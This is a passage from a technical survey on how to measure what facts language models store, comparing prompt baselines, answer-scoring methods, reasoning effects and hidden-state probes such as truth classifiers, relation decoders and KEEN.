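$D_r$ is the set of training facts for relation $r$, and $t_r(s)$ is the prompt with subject $s$ filled in. A gold answer with probability 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum and one with probability 0.5 adds 0.7, so training raises the probabilities of the gold answers. Starting the vectors from the words of a handwritten prompt works slightly better than starting them from random values.

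The table gives the accuracy of each method with BERT-base on LAMA. The LPAQA row is for the best single template.

| Method | Training facts per relation | All relations | One-to-one relations | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | – | 22.0% | 1.8% | 23.8% |
| Handwritten prompt | none | 31.1% | 68.0% | 21.8% |
| LPAQA | about 950 | 34.1% | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| AutoPrompt | 1,000 | 42.2% | 58.0% | 31.3% |
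| OptiPrompt | 1,000 | 48.6% | 59.6% | 38.4% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the one-to-one column, which covers countries and their capitals, shows that tuning doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues suspect that a random search rarely finds the few prompts that work well for these relations. Tuning also gains little from learning which answers are common, because each capital is the answer for only one country. For other relations, some of the improvement from tuning may come from better guessing, although OptiPrompt also beat the other methods on facts that the researchers' controls could not guess.

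Even a readable prompt can help a model guess the answer. Jiang and colleagues found that "x is elected y" worked better than "x has the position of y". Wu and colleagues point out that "elected" rules out unelected positions such as professor, so the prompt supplies part of the answer.

AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt need gradients, so the tester must have access to the model's weights. With a closed commercial model, a tester can still try many wordings and keep the one that works best on a training set of facts.

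### Three scores for a candidate answer

Some probes choose between answers that the tester supplies. A fair baseline for them has to score the same candidates. One score is the sequence probability $P(a \mid q)$ of an answer $a$ to a question $q$, which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. Another is the length-normalised probability, which for an answer of $n$ tokens is

$$P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid q) = P(a \mid q)^{1/n}.$$

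This is an average (the geometric mean) of the token probabilities, so a long answer does not lose merely for being long.

The third score, P(True), shows the model the question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. If the model gives the words "True" and "False" probabilities $p_T$ and $p_F$, then

$$P(\text{True} \mid q, a) = \frac{p_T}{p_T + p_F}.$$

Suppose a tester asks which city Sri Lanka's parliament sits in. The answer is Sri Jayawardenepura Kotte, or Kotte for short, and the tempting mistake is Colombo, the largest city. The scores might look like this, using invented but plausible probabilities.

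| Candidate | Token probabilities | Sequence | Normalised | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombo | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Kandy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Kotte | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Sri Jayawardenepura Kotte | 0.25 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Colombo has the highest sequence probability, 0.36, but only because the right city's 0.41 is split between its two names. Listing the accepted names of each answer and adding up their probabilities fixes this. MyriadLAMA includes alternative names, for example "UK" and "Britain". One name must not be the beginning of another, because the probability of "John" already includes that of "John Lennon".

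Normalisation gives the full name a much higher score, mostly because the name's later tokens are easy to predict. A wrong answer with a long, predictable name would benefit just as much. The same problem makes averaging a poor choice for BEAR.

P(True) scores each candidate separately, so synonyms don't compete for probability and the scores need not add up to 1. It requires one extra query per candidate. However, some models tend to rate whatever answer they are given as true, as with Colombo's score of 0.60 here. If this tendency is equally strong for every candidate, it doesn't affect their order, but it makes a cut-off at 0.5 unreliable.

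None of the three scores is always best, so a tester should report all of them or choose one using a separate set of facts. *Inside-Out* used all three as its output baselines.

### Sampling and voting

Sampling requires only the model's replies. The tester asks the same question many times, groups replies that mean the same thing, and takes the largest group as the answer. In the Sri Lankan example, 100 replies would contain about 36 for Colombo and 41 for the right city, split between its two names, so without grouping the tester would choose Colombo.

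Calderon and colleagues use a stricter rule. They draw eight replies per question and require more than half of the gradable ones to be correct. A model that answers a question correctly 41% of the time would pass only about one time in five, even if its correct answer was more common than any wrong one. Both rules are reasonable, but they can give quite different scores on the same replies.

A much more generous measure, pass@k, counts a question as solved if at least one of k replies is correct. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, used it with up to 100 replies to find which answers a model can reach at all. It is a poor measure of stored facts when answers are easy to guess. A guess that is right 5% of the time has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. Pass@k also relies on the gold answer to pick out the correct reply, and a user of the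 model would not have that answer.

The share of replies that agree can also measure a model's confidence. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba compared each model's most probable answer with 100 sampled ones. With four examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama-2-7B was underconfident by 9 points on average, while the chat version was overconfident by 21 points and less accurate. High agreement between a chat model's replies is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

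### When the wording changes the answer

ParaRel, by Elazar and colleagues (2021), tests whether a model gives the same answer to different wordings of the same fact. MyriadLAMA does the same with many more wordings. The usual consistency score is the share of wording pairs that get the same answer. If four wordings produce Paris, Paris, Paris and Lyon, three of the six pairs match and consistency is 0.5. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

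Older models' scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, wrote at least five equivalent prompts for each relation. On the relation between people and the languages they speak, BERT-large scored 3.9% with the worst prompt and 65.4% with the best. Its answers also changed with the name used for the subject. It gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." and Chicago as the capital of "America". The ranking of the models changed with the prompt on 31 of the 32 relations.

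Their remedy is to sample several prompts and several names for each subject and average the results. To test this, they ranked eight models on 1,000 random sets of relations and counted how often the most common ranking came up. It came up in 5.5% of runs with one random prompt and name each time, 25.5% with LAMA's original prompts, and 68.5% with averaging.

An average over templates is a fair way to compare models, but it understates what a model has stored. In MyriadLAMA, Llama-3-8B scored 34% with an average template and no examples, 71% with the best template for each relation, and 88% when a right answer to any template counted. With four matching examples, the average template reached 73%, slightly better than choosing the best template for each relation. The 88% is hard to interpret because the model gets a hundred chances to guess, one per template.

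Newer models seem much less sensitive to wording on average. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed the source text with natural rephrasings, for 13 models with and without reasoning. None of their 104 statistical tests found a significant difference in performance. Results on many individual questions can change while the average stays about the same, so this finding is compatible with that of Faghih and colleagues. Calderon and colleagues had also discarded every fact with an ambiguous question. A tester who needs only an overall score for a recent model can probably manage with a few wordings. Testing a claim about particular facts takes more wordings, for example the claim that a new probe finds facts that prompts miss.

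### When the prompt favours an answer

Some prompts bias a model toward certain answers whatever the subject is. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* examined this by removing the subject and recording BERT's predictions from the rest of the sentence. The prompts that scored well on LAMA were largely those that biased BERT toward answers common in LAMA. Accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WikiUNI, where the answers are balanced.

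A tester can measure this bias by replacing the subject with something meaningless, such as "N/A" or a question mark. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba define the bias of a prompt as

$$\text{bias} = 1 - \frac{H}{H_{\max}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the resulting probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the candidates, and $H_{\max}$ is its largest possible value. The bias is 0 if all candidates are equally likely and 1 if one of them gets everything. With the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements", the answer "science" had a probability of 53%, compared with 8% on average over all templates for that relation.

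Averaging over templates reduces the bias, because different templates skew the model toward different answers. In an earlier version of the MyriadLAMA paper, *What Matters in Learning Facts in Language Models?* (2024), averaging lowered the bias of one BERT model from 0.30 to 0.22.

Calibration is a more direct correction. It divides an answer's probability by the probability the same answer gets when a meaningless string replaces the subject. Suppose a model gives Rome 0.17 and Florence 0.12 as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. If the same prompt with "N/A" gives Rome 0.10 and Florence 0.02, the ratios are 1.7 and 6, and Florence, the right answer, moves to the top. The method can overcorrect, since a town with a probability of 0.0004 for "N/A" and 0.004 for Conti has a ratio of 10 and would rank above both cities. Calibrating only among candidates that already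 have a reasonable probability is safer. Calibration may also lower accuracy on a benchmark with skewed answers, because the prompt's bias was helping the model guess.

Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem because a model may be biased toward a particular letter. *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about France, measures this bias as the share of answers that would have to change to match the distribution of correct letters. Without examples in the prompt, the base model Gemma-4-E2B mostly picked A and had a bias of 38.3 points. Adding examples reduced its bias to 11.2 points and another model's from 34.5 to 4.8. Models that scored no better than chance kept most of their bias even with examples. Shuffling the options also helps. Calderon and colleagues asked each question eight times and put the right answer in each of the four positions twice, so a model that always picks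 A gets exactly a quarter right.

### Letting the model reason first

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this helps even with simple facts, where there is nothing to work out. Gekhman and colleagues tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions. It nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA Verified at high values of k. Questions labelled as complex did not benefit noticeably more than simple ones.

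To find out why, they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table shows the accuracy of single answers.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Filler alone produced most of the gain in single answers. Writing "Let me think." once helped less than repeating it, so the extra computation matters, not just the switch to reasoning mode. Over many samples, filler fell clearly short of real reasoning. The rest of the gain seems to come from recalling related facts. Without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly after listing the earlier kings. The researchers extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer,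 and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k.

Reasoning can also mislead the model. On EntityQuestions, 71% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, but only 32% were correct when at least one was false. Much of this gap arises because the model makes more errors in both its reasoning and its answers on hard questions. Among answers to the same question, the gap was much smaller but did not disappear.

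The best models that Calderon and colleagues tested failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts without reasoning, and 11–12% with it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts that the model had not encoded. Reasoning therefore seems mostly to retrieve stored facts, though some correct answers may be inferences or educated guesses.

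A model's default settings may not produce its best answers. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. GPT-OSS-20B gained 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. Prompts like this are easy enough to include. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve direct recall without any reasoning. This training changes the model, so the result is not a prompt baseline for the original.

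### The smallest adequate set of prompt baselines

A new probe should beat at least the following baselines on the same facts.

| Baseline | Labelled facts needed | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A question with at least four examples from the same relation, in five wordings, scored by average and by majority vote | A few per relation | The plain prompt was badly worded or left the form of the answer unclear |
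| The same question with reasoning on, if the model supports it | A few per relation | The model can state the fact after more computation |
| Sequence probability with synonyms added up, normalised probability, and P(True) | None | The probe repeats what the output probabilities already show |
| A prompt tuned on the probe's own training facts | As many as the probe uses | The probe did better only because it had training data |

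The third baseline is essential for a probe that chooses between supplied answers, because producing an answer is harder than recognising one. The fourth baseline applies only to probes that need training. It can be OptiPrompt if the model's weights are available, and otherwise the best of several dozen wordings. The tester should choose wordings, examples and calibration using facts outside the test set. Using test facts gives the baseline an unfair advantage, and a good probe may appear to fail.

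Testing a model this way is affordable. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of testing one leading model on their benchmark at about $500, for roughly 344,000 replies with and without reasoning. At the same average price, asking 1,000 questions in five wordings, with eight replies to each wording, would cost about $60.

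## Training a classifier on hidden states

Researchers have trained classifier probes to recover an attribute of a subject, to tell true statements from false ones, and to estimate from a subject's name how much a model knows about it. The training procedure is similar for all three, and careless choices can inflate a probe's score by several points.

### The training procedure

To separate true statements, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", from false ones, a tester first runs every statement through the target model and saves the hidden state of one token at every layer. Testers usually choose the last token, because in a left-to-right model only its hidden state can reflect the whole statement. For the same reason, a probe of a subject uses the last token of the subject's name.

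The surrounding text also affects the results. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, predicted the locations of places and the dates of events. Random tokens in front of a name made the predictions clearly worse, while an explicit question about the location or date hardly changed them. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, put "This document describes" before each name because the first position in an input often has unusual hidden states. Researchers don't always report which token's hidden state they used, and Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, had to inspect another team's code to find out.

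The tester then standardises the hidden states by subtracting from each number in the vector its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Some of these numbers are much larger than others, and without this step the penalty described below would favour them. The means and standard deviations should come from the training facts only.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the standardised vector $x$ by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

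$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The first part is small when the probabilities match the labels. The second part penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

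The penalty is necessary because hidden states are long vectors (4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B). With 1,000 training statements, a classifier without a penalty can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. Long vectors can also distort other measures. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured how well hidden states cluster by the person or thing they refer to, and found that random vectors scored almost perfectly when they were long enough. The researchers therefore compressed the hidden states to 20 numbers, which lowered Llama-2-7B's score by only 3%.

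The best layer to probe depends on the task. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, Sakata and colleagues could best identify people and things at around layers 6 to 8, while truth probes have done best at layer 16. Testers therefore try many layers, but reporting the best result on the test set inflates the score. If a probe has learned nothing and the test set has 200 statements, each layer's accuracy will be around 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and the best of 32 independent results will average about 57%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller, but it can still exceed the gap between two methods.

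To avoid this, the tester sets the test facts aside and divides the rest into, say, five folds. For every layer and every value of $\lambda$, the tester trains on four folds, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been scored once. The tester then retrains on all five folds using the combination with the best average score, and runs the resulting classifier once on the test set. Fixing the layer in advance also works. Gottesman and Geva averaged the hidden states from three neighbouring layers about three-quarters of the way through the model.

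The split between training and test facts determines what a good score means. If a true statement about Kampala is in the training set and a false one is in the test set, the probe may benefit from having been trained on a statement about the same city. All statements about a subject should therefore be in the same set. Testing on a whole relation or topic left out of training is harder, and testing on a dataset from another source is harder still.

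A single training run isn't enough. Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, warn that linear probes for facts in large databases give highly variable results, and that using them to compare two models increases the variance further. Repeating the procedure with different data splits shows how much the results vary.

### Reading places and dates from a name

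The simplest design predicts an attribute of a subject from the hidden state of its name. Gurnee and Tegmark collected six datasets of about 20,000 to 40,000 names each, including places around the world, historical figures and news headlines. They used ridge regression, which predicts numbers instead of classes and has the same kind of penalty:

$$\hat{W}=\arg\min_W \lVert Y-AW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2.$$

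Each row of $A$ is a hidden state, and the same row of $Y$ holds the latitude and longitude of the place or the date of the event. The table shows the results for Llama-2-70B. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true values that the probe explains. The error columns give the share of other names whose predictions are closer to a name's true place or date than its own prediction is, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random.

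| Dataset | $R^2$, linear probe | $R^2$, neural network | Error, normal split | Error, whole block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

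A small neural network did hardly better than the linear probe, so a linear probe seems to be enough for this kind of information. However, the $R^2$ for the world map could be high even if the hidden states only indicate which country a place is in. The probe could learn each country's average coordinates from the training labels, put every French town in the middle of France, and still score well.

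To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries, and in the other datasets whole states, boroughs, centuries, decades or years. The error on the world map more than doubled but stayed well below the random level. The probe tended to place a held-out country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. They call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, because the model may have features for regions that cross borders. The error rose much less for dates than for places.

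Their comparisons are mostly between models, layers and types of probe, so they don't show how much of the map could be drawn from the names alone. Anyone who adapts this design to measure stored facts should also train the same regression on the spelling of the names.

### Decoding a relation with one matrix

The object of most facts is a word rather than a number such as a coordinate. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for one matrix per relation that turns the subject's hidden state into one that produces the object. For "plays the instrument", the matrix should turn the state for Miles Davis into one that produces "trumpet".

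They obtained the matrix from the model itself. For each of eight known facts, they calculated how a small change in the subject's hidden state $s$ would change the final hidden state. The average of these derivatives gives a matrix $W$, and the approximation is

$$o \approx \beta W s+b.$$

The vector $b$ is also an average over the eight facts. $W$ underestimates the size of the changes, and the factor $\beta$ corrects for this. The model's output layer then converts $o$ into a word.

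The researchers tested 47 relations and counted how often the matrix gave the same first token as the full model. For almost half of the relations, the tokens matched for more than 60% of subjects. The obvious baseline, a linear regression trained on eight facts, did worse. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia, 2025) later reported 90% agreement for a similar method on relations between forms of a word.

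Agreement with the model's answers does not measure how many facts it stores. Hernandez and colleagues kept only facts that the target model already got right, which for GPT-J was 4,652 of 9,696 factual examples. The method can also miss facts that the model has. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a fact.

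One of their experiments looks more like a test of knowledge that the output does not show. They stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. On prompts like this, the model gave the correct answer 2% of the time, while the matrix, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave it 54% of the time. This shows that the hidden state kept the right answer despite the misleading text. But the researchers had chosen facts that GPT-J gets right without the distraction, so a plain prompt would have found all of them.

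In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) later concluded that these matrices mostly extract a broad property, such as gender or country, rather than a specific relation. They applied each relation's matrix to the subjects of every other relation. Three matrices that link occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics to a gender were almost interchangeable, with an accuracy of about 65% in any combination. The occupation matrix even did better on characteristics than the matrix made for characteristics.

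In a factual probe, a matrix for "country of birth" may return whatever country the model associates with a person. For most people, that is also their country of birth, so a good test set needs enough people for whom the two may differ, such as Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw and made her career in France.

Christ and colleagues also trained a compact network that produces a matrix for any relation in a collection. On new subjects from 79 relations, it averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always giving each relation's most common answer. It did worse than this baseline on 22 relations. On relations absent from training, it worked only when the training set included a very similar one. Arithmetic was an exception, and the network scored 96% on new operations such as adding a different number.

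### Telling true statements from false ones

A truth probe takes a complete statement, or a question with a proposed answer, and predicts whether the statement or answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues trained one in *Inside-Out*. Much of the work on truth probes goes back to Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They used templates to make true statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies, then replaced part of each one at random to create false statements. ChatGPT wrote a sixth set on general science.

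Their classifier was a small neural network. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not learn which answers are common within the test topic. At layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, it averaged 83% accuracy, ranging from 69% for elements to 92% for cities. The best baseline, which was to ask a model whether each statement was true, got 56%. The same classifier trained on BERT's hidden states got 54%. Servedio and colleagues repeated the experiment and got almost identical results.

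The gap between 83% and 56% is large, but the baseline was barely better than guessing, so it was easy to beat. The probe also did worse on 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7B, where it reached 64% at best. The best layers for these sentences were near the end of the model, whereas layer 20 had been best for OPT on the templates. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%, but a tester with no labelled examples of the new kind of text would not know which cut-off to use.

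Burns, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a truth probe without any labels. They wrote every question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". If the probe gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, training minimises

$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term of the loss penalises the probe when its probabilities for the "yes" and "no" versions of a question don't add up to 1, since exactly one version can be true. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method also standardises the hidden states of the "yes" and "no" versions separately, because otherwise the probe could satisfy both conditions by detecting which word was present. Across six models and ten datasets, the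 method was about 4 points more accurate than asking the model directly. The loss stays the same if the probe swaps true and false, so someone still has to decide which output means "true".

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained an even simpler probe on labeled statements. They averaged the hidden states of the true and false statements separately and used the difference as a "truth direction". Because this probe has so little to fit, it is less likely to pick up accidental patterns. It transferred between quite different topics, such as comparing numbers and translating Spanish words.

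### Negation and the search for a truth direction

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that the probes of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues failed to generalise in very basic ways. For example, probes trained on ordinary statements often did no better than chance on the same kind of statement containing "not".

They also objected on conceptual grounds that a probe could satisfy Burns and colleagues' loss just as well by detecting whether a statement is commonly believed as by detecting whether it is true. Common belief behaves much like truth, since if most people believe a statement, they don't believe its negation. Labels help only if the training set contains statements for which the two properties differ. A false statement such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34" doesn't distinguish them, because few people believe it.

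*Truth is Universal* (2024) answers the first objection by explaining why negation breaks the probes. It describes a hidden state roughly as

$$h=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is an average, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ separates true from false in both types of statement. $t_P$ also separates them, but points the opposite way for negated statements.

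A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum $t_G+t_P$, because the two always point the same way in its training data. True and false negated statements differ along $t_G-t_P$. How well the probe separates them depends on the product

$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2.$$

If both directions are equally strong, this is zero and the probe performs at chance. The probe is wrong more often than right if $t_P$ is stronger. This failure is fairly easy to fix, because training on both types of statement lets the probe find $t_G$ alone. Marks and Tegmark had likewise found that training on statements and their opposites improved transfer.

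The conceptual objection is harder to answer. A probe that handles negation could still detect whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true, and a tester can check this only with statements that are widely believed but false, or true but surprising. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves later proposed standards for deciding when a hidden state represents something like a belief. The probe must be accurate, coherent and work across different subjects, and the model must use the information the probe detects.

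Other changes of wording besides negation also cause trouble. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trained truth probes on several models and tested them on superficially altered versions of the same statements. True and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less similar to the model's training data. The experiments used the layer that worked best on the original statements for the altered ones too, which gives the originals a slight advantage, so a small part of the drop may come from the choice of layer.

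### Truth, plausibility and easy questions

A probe can separate true from false statements without relying on factual knowledge if the false ones are improbable enough as text. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes the claim that zebras fly to get around. Any model trained on text about animals will assign this sentence a low probability, and a probe could detect that.

A probe can also predict the label from the answer alone. Most chemical elements are solid at room temperature. If a tester writes one true statement per element and creates a false one by swapping in another state at random, "solid" appears mostly in true statements, and "liquid" and "gas" mostly in false ones. Labeling every "solid" statement true would be correct about nine times out of ten. A probe can learn this rule from a random split of the data, but not if the whole topic is held out of training.

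Labels can also correlate with the form of a model's own replies. If wrong answers are often long and hesitant and correct ones are short, a probe can score well by detecting length or hesitation. Testers can reduce this problem by cutting every reply down to the answer itself, or by comparing only answers of similar form.

Servedio and colleagues used the target model's own probabilities to build harder false statements. They put every possible wrong answer into the template, calculated the probability the model assigned to each sentence, and sampled from the most probable ones. They also dropped facts for which the true statement was not in the most probable tenth, so that the test covered only facts the model was likely to have learned. The resulting false statements were often slightly more probable than the true ones.

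On the five template topics, the accuracy of the original Llama-2-7B probe fell from 83% to 74%. For animals, it fell from 79% to 58%, which suggests that absurd statements had raised the earlier score a lot. Training on the harder statements brought the average up to 77%. A probe that only measured how probable a sentence is would have done no better than chance, so much of the score must come from something closer to truth. However, some of the sets were small, and the one about animals had only 116 statements.

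The researchers then used answers the models wrote themselves. They asked each question from the quiz dataset TriviaQA ten times and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. Probes trained and tested on these answers reached only 59% for Llama-2-7B and 58% for OPT-6.7B, and adjusting the cut-off did not help. Results on two other question sets were similar.

A test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers to every question is unusually hard because a probe can't do well just by recognising easy questions, as it can on most datasets. Suppose half of the questions are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while it gets 10% of the hard ones right. A probe that recognises easy questions and ignores the answers would predict correctness with 90% accuracy. On the balanced test, the same probe would score 50%. A tester should therefore report how well a probe ranks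 answers to the same question, as well as its score over all questions.

A probe can also pick up the model's uncertainty, which is closely related to difficulty, since the output probabilities are computed from the hidden states. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect errors in models' own answers. The probes did better with hidden states from the tokens of the exact answer than with those from the end of the reply. But probes trained on one dataset transferred poorly to others, and where they did transfer, they rarely beat a score based on the model's output probabilities. The probes that transferred may therefore have been detecting mostly the model's uncertainty.

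*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative recent data. It studies OLMo 2, a family of open models whose public training text let the researchers check which subjects had appeared in it. Its headline comparison is that hidden states encode rare facts with 84% separability, while the smallest model answers only 54% of the questions correctly. These numbers are not comparable, because the 84% is the average probability that a linear probe gave to correct answers. A probe that gave 0.84 to every answer, right or wrong, would get the same figure.

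They also used Azaria and Mitchell's type of classifier to score all four options of each multiple-choice question, and counted how often the right option scored highest. This allows a fairer comparison with the model, because guessing gives 25% for both.

| Questions | Method | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects seen once in training | Model's answer | 53.6% | 60.9% | 68.2% |
| | Classifier | 75.7% | 77.5% | 79.4% |
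| Current events after the cutoff | Model's answer | 32.9% | 36.4% | 43.8% |
| | Classifier | 52.9% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| News quiz after the cutoff | Model's answer | 33.9% | 38.2% | 43.6% |
| | Classifier | 34.6% | 27.9% | 40.6% |

For rare subjects, the classifier beats the model by 22 points at the smallest size and 11 at the largest. It also beats the model by 12 to 20 points on current events, which the models can't have stored, so its lead on rare subjects may not be evidence that the models store facts they fail to express, or that larger models express more of them. The classifier has no such advantage on the news quiz.

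The wrong options in some of these questions may be easy to spot, because Ye and colleagues had another language model write the questions about seen subjects, and machine-written wrong options can differ in style from the right one. The design also put the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers removed post-cutoff questions that any of the three models had answered correctly in an open format and averaged each model's accuracy over 11 replies, ten of them random samples. Training a classifier only on the text of the questions and options would show how much of the advantage on rare subjects is real.

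The comparison only includes models with up to 32 billion parameters. Between the smallest model and the largest, the classifier improved by less than 4 points on rare subjects, while the model's own answers improved by almost 15. If this trend continues in larger models, a probe will have less to add, at least on multiple-choice questions like these.

### Estimating knowledge from a name

Gottesman and Geva built a broader probe called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities). Given only a subject's name, such as Napoleon, it predicts what share of questions about that subject the model will answer correctly. A developer could use this estimate to decide when the model should look something up.

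They took 3,472 subjects from PopQA and wrote 5.3 questions about each on average. The hidden states come from the last token of the name. After scaling and averaging them over three layers into a vector $z$, the probe computes

$$f(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot z}}$$

and training minimises the squared difference between $f(z)$ and the model's actual accuracy on that subject. The test subjects did not appear in training.

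Across six models, the correlation between the probe's predicted accuracy and actual accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.68. The strongest baseline was the same kind of probe applied to the output of the last attention layer. Its correlations were between 0.50 and 0.63, so the hidden-state probe improved on it by only 0.04 to 0.08. The number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page was a much weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.32.

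Page views were also a weaker baseline than they needed to be, because a few famous subjects have enormous numbers of views, which distorts the correlation. Taking logarithms reduces this distortion. When the researchers did this, KEEN still did better in nearly every test. But in one test, where the task was to predict the share of correct claims in biographies written by Vicuna-13B, the correlation for page views rose from 0.37 to 0.65, almost equal to KEEN's 0.66.

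KEEN's success may also come from the subject's name, which can reveal the type of subject. "Charlton Athletic F.C." is obviously a football club, and questions about football clubs may be easier than questions about novels. In one version of the probe, the words "Players", "Senator" and "Movie" were among the features that raised the estimate, so the type of subject probably matters. A tester could check this by training a word-counting model on the names, or by predicting each subject's score from the average for its type.

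Other evidence suggests that KEEN responds to what the model knows about a subject, not just to the subject's type. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B further on Wikipedia text about 20 subjects, one at a time. Accuracy on those subjects rose by 0.16 on average, and the unchanged probe's estimate rose by 0.18. The subjects' names and types stayed the same, so neither can explain the increase.

The same training made the model worse at answering questions about other subjects, while the probe's estimates for those subjects barely changed. For 85 such subjects, the researchers fed hidden states from the middle of the retrained model directly into a later layer, which restored accuracy almost to its original level. They conclude that the model still had the information but its last layers suppressed it. Their scoring was generous because it counted a question as correct if the transfer worked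 from any one of four layers.

KEEN needs one pass through the model per subject, while asking all the questions takes 5 to 27. However, it gives only an average, so an estimate of 55% for Napoleon does not show whether the model knows which military academy he attended. Its estimates also tend to be too high for subjects the model knows little about and too low for those it knows well. KEEN is therefore better suited to finding gaps in a model's knowledge than to testing claims about individual facts.

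## Checking what the probe learned from its own training data

Tuned prompts and classifier probes both learn from known facts, often several hundred per relation. Testers keep these facts out of the test set. Early work on factual probing largely assumed that this was enough, since facts about some people should not help a probe predict facts about others. Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption by predicting LAMA's answers without a language model.

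### Guessing answers from the training facts

"Factual Probing Is [MASK]" fits two simple predictors to the training facts that AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt use. The first, the class prior, always predicts the relation's most common object in those facts, and it gets 17.3% of LAMA right. This is a fairer comparison for a trained probe than LAMA's frequency baseline, which gets 22.0% but uses the test data.

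The second predictor, Naive Bayes, also uses the tokens $w_i$ of the subject's name. It picks the object $o$ with the highest value of

$$P(o\mid r)\prod_i P(w_i\mid o),\qquad P(w_i\mid o)=\frac{\text{count}(o,w_i)+1}{\sum_{w}\left(\text{count}(o,w)+1\right)}.$$

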